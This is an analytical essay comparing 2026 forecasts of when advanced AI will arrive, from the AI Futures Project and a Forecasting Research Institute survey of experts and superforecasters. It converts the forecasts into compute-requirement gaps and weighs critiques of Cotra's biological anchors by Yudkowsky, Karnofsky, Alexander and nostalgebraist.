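In 2026 the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute published dates more than twenty years apart for superficially similar milestones. In November, Lifland and colleagues, relying mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They also thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, but it only has to replace researchers, so it is the wrong milestone to compare with a survey about the whole economy.

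The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters from 20 April to 11 May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

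The condition matters when comparing these forecasts, because a 50% chance by 2050, given an event that is itself 80% likely, is about a 40% chance overall. If we treat the group's median answers as one person's, the experts give overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

Other differences are harder to remove. The survey requires less ability than TED-AI does, which should make its date earlier. Its cost limit, the need for a commercial product and the wait for a majority to agree should make its date later. The AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel's answers presumably account for the risk of one. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

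The next table converts both forecasts on the reference path, treating each survey year as the start of that year.

| Forecast | Probability | Date | OOMs gained from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | 35–65% | End of 2027 | 1 |
| Experts, AGI | 20% | 2039 | 5.25 |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 40% | 2047 | 7.25 |
| Experts, AGI | 40% | 2050 | 8 |
| Experts, AGI | 60% | 2065 | 11.75 |

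The three years between the experts and the superforecasters amount to only 0.75 OOMs, much less than the uncertainty that compute-based forecasters usually report about their own requirements. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about 7 OOMs, and it also appears when we compare probabilities at fixed years. Even the project's least confident author gave TED-AI a higher probability by the end of 2027 than the experts gave AGI by 2039.

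If growth since GPT-3 has been slightly above 1 OOM a year, the largest runs have probably reached around 10^30 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. The AI Futures Project's date then implies a requirement near 10^31. The experts' date of 2050 implies one near 10^38, just above the centre of Cotra's long-horizon anchor. If the experts expected growth to stay at 1 OOM a year, 2050 would imply 10^53 FLOP, above the highest requirements Cotra took seriously. Their date only makes sense in terms of compute if they expect growth to slow a great deal.

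The AI Futures Project assumes a faster path as well as a smaller gap. If AI-run research raises growth to 1.7 OOMs a year, the end of 2027 corresponds to a gap of 1.7 OOMs. Combining each gap with each path shows how much the forecast date depends on each.

| Growth path | Gap of 1.7 OOMs | Gap of 8 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference path | September 2028 | 2050 |
| 1.7 OOMs a year until 2030, then 0.25 | End of 2027 | Mid-2041 |
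| 1.7 OOMs a year throughout | End of 2027 | Late 2031 |

Lowering the gap alone moves the experts' forecast of 2050 about 21 years earlier, which removes nearly all of the 22-year disagreement. Raising growth alone moves it about 18 years earlier, provided that the faster growth lasts. The two sides can therefore stay decades apart only if they disagree about both the gap and growth. If the experts became convinced that AI-run research would keep growth high into the 2030s, most of the disagreement would disappear even if they kept their estimate of the requirement.

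### Forecasts that do not come from compute

A shorter-term question in the survey gives some evidence about the panel's view of growth. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the task length would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the same experts' median forecast for eight hours was 2030. Either they expected a sharp slowdown almost at once, or they answered each question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

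Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, found that his own numbers were also too low. This record is a reason to give less weight to the panel's near-term growth assumptions. It is weaker evidence about the 2040s, for which no forecast can be scored yet.

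The 2022 tournament shows more directly that forecasters need not derive a date from a compute requirement. Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' own growth inputs, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked for that probability directly. Hadshar warns that they would probably have rejected the model's assumptions, including its requirement distribution. They also gave the same burst of economic growth only a 3% chance by 2100, though its probability can't be lower by 2100 than by 2070.

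An implied requirement is still useful for such a forecaster, but it measures the total expected delay in units of compute. The experts' 8 OOMs may include the time needed to make AI cheap enough, to teach it judgement or to persuade a sceptical majority. A larger training run wouldn't necessarily shorten any of these, so evidence about the true compute requirement might not change the experts' date much.

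### Whether new methods make the requirement meaningless

Yudkowsky's objection applies even when both forecasters reason carefully from compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast strong AI for around 2010. The imagined Moravec says that even if he has made two one-OOM errors in the same direction, the date moves by only about seven years. This calculation is the median-shift rule at 3.5 years per OOM. Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly perfect, since supercomputers reached ten trillion operations a second in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive then.

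According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. People can graph the available computing power but know almost nothing about how much they will need. If researchers reach AGI by a method nobody has thought of yet, the FLOP needed for today's methods are irrelevant.

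Forecasters usually reply that algorithmic progress already covers new methods. Yudkowsky tested this claim against the period from 2006 to 2021. At Cotra's assumed rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times as efficient over those years. Researchers using the techniques of 2006, from before deep learning, should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times its compute. Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false. A steady multiplier can describe improvements to a method that already works, but not the arrival of a new method for a task that the old one could not have done at any affordable scale.

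Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's compute requirement works better as a soft upper bound. He quotes her argument that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, someone will plausibly have built it by that route or a cheaper one. New methods would then make the date earlier than calculated, but the calculation would still exclude much later dates. Cotra nevertheless treated her median as a rough central estimate, because other considerations, such as a general burden of proof, favored later dates.

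The reply shows that the number carries some information, but it also makes forecasts harder to compare. An upper bound of 10^35 and a best guess of 10^32 can describe the same belief. Barnett started from a higher distribution, which he regarded as an upper bound, and moved it down by a few orders of magnitude to get his own. Some of the gap between the centre of his distribution and Cotra's may therefore reflect a difference in what the two numbers represent.

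A bound also requires that the route that needs more compute would work. Yudkowsky doubted this and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He was wrong, but in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander credits him with a sound argument for dates before 2050, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

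People disagree about whether a new method has already arrived. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024, which use extra computation while answering, are too small a change to count. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calls them exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 used at most about 1 OOM more training compute than GPT-4, compared with 2 OOMs between earlier generations. A commenter replied that this extra computation had given about two years of progress almost for free, but that adding more soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace many OOMs of training.

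Using the commenter's figures, a forecaster could treat the change as a single reduction of about 2 OOMs in the gap. That makes a date before 2030 two years earlier and moves the 8-OOM date from 2050 to 2042. The method remains usable after one discovery of this size, but several at unpredictable times would make the requirement too unstable to support a date decades away.

The rebuttal also disputes Alexander's defence of the biological anchors, that the highest and lowest roughly cancel and leave a plausible middle. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity. Five factors that are each wrong by about a factor of two give a typical combined error of 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 OOMs, or less than a factor of five. If one factor has no connection to the answer, the error has no such limit, and an average near the truth is luck. Alexander leaves open whether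 Cotra's average was luck.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the biological anchors with trends in time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue, so new methods change the forecast as soon as they change those trends. Lifland and colleagues still call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines ability.

### Whether the answer rests on the hardware trend

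The blogger nostalgebraist accepted for the sake of argument that there is a compute requirement, but objected that Cotra's result mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. With enough decades of cheaper computing, developers can afford almost any requirement, even a simulation of evolution. In the figures under discussion, Cotra's 78% chance of enough compute by 2100 fell to 52% with about 4 OOMs less hardware progress, and to 34% after removing another 3. One defender answered that this is unsurprising, because each lost OOM removes about 6 percentage points, roughly as expected when the probability is spread over some 20 OOMs of possible requirements.

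That answer explains the size of the effect but doesn't make the hardware forecast more secure. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, because the price of computation had recently halved about every 3.5 years, rather than every 2.5 as she assumed. Over fifty years, the difference comes to 1.7 OOMs. A commenter added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. At those rates, a factory that cost $17 billion in 2020 would cost the whole world's annual output by around 2080. Another participant pointed out that each factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

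So far, compute per dollar for AI has improved slightly faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander replies to nostalgebraist that continued hardware progress is a background assumption, like the absence of a meteor strike, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. The meteor comparison is weak because the hardware trend helps set the date in every scenario. His point about Moore's law is stronger, but only for forecasters who expect a small compute gap. He also grants that nostalgebraist was right about the broader danger of a complicated model depending on one or two loosely estimated numbers, though the estimate that proved wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress.

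The hardware trend still matters a great deal for larger gaps. If hardware stopped improving in 2030 and algorithms still improved 1.3x a year, a 5-OOM gap would close in 2047 instead of 2038, and the 8-OOM gap implied by the experts' forecast of 2050 would close around 2074. Both gaps would close even later if a lack of new computers slowed algorithmic progress.
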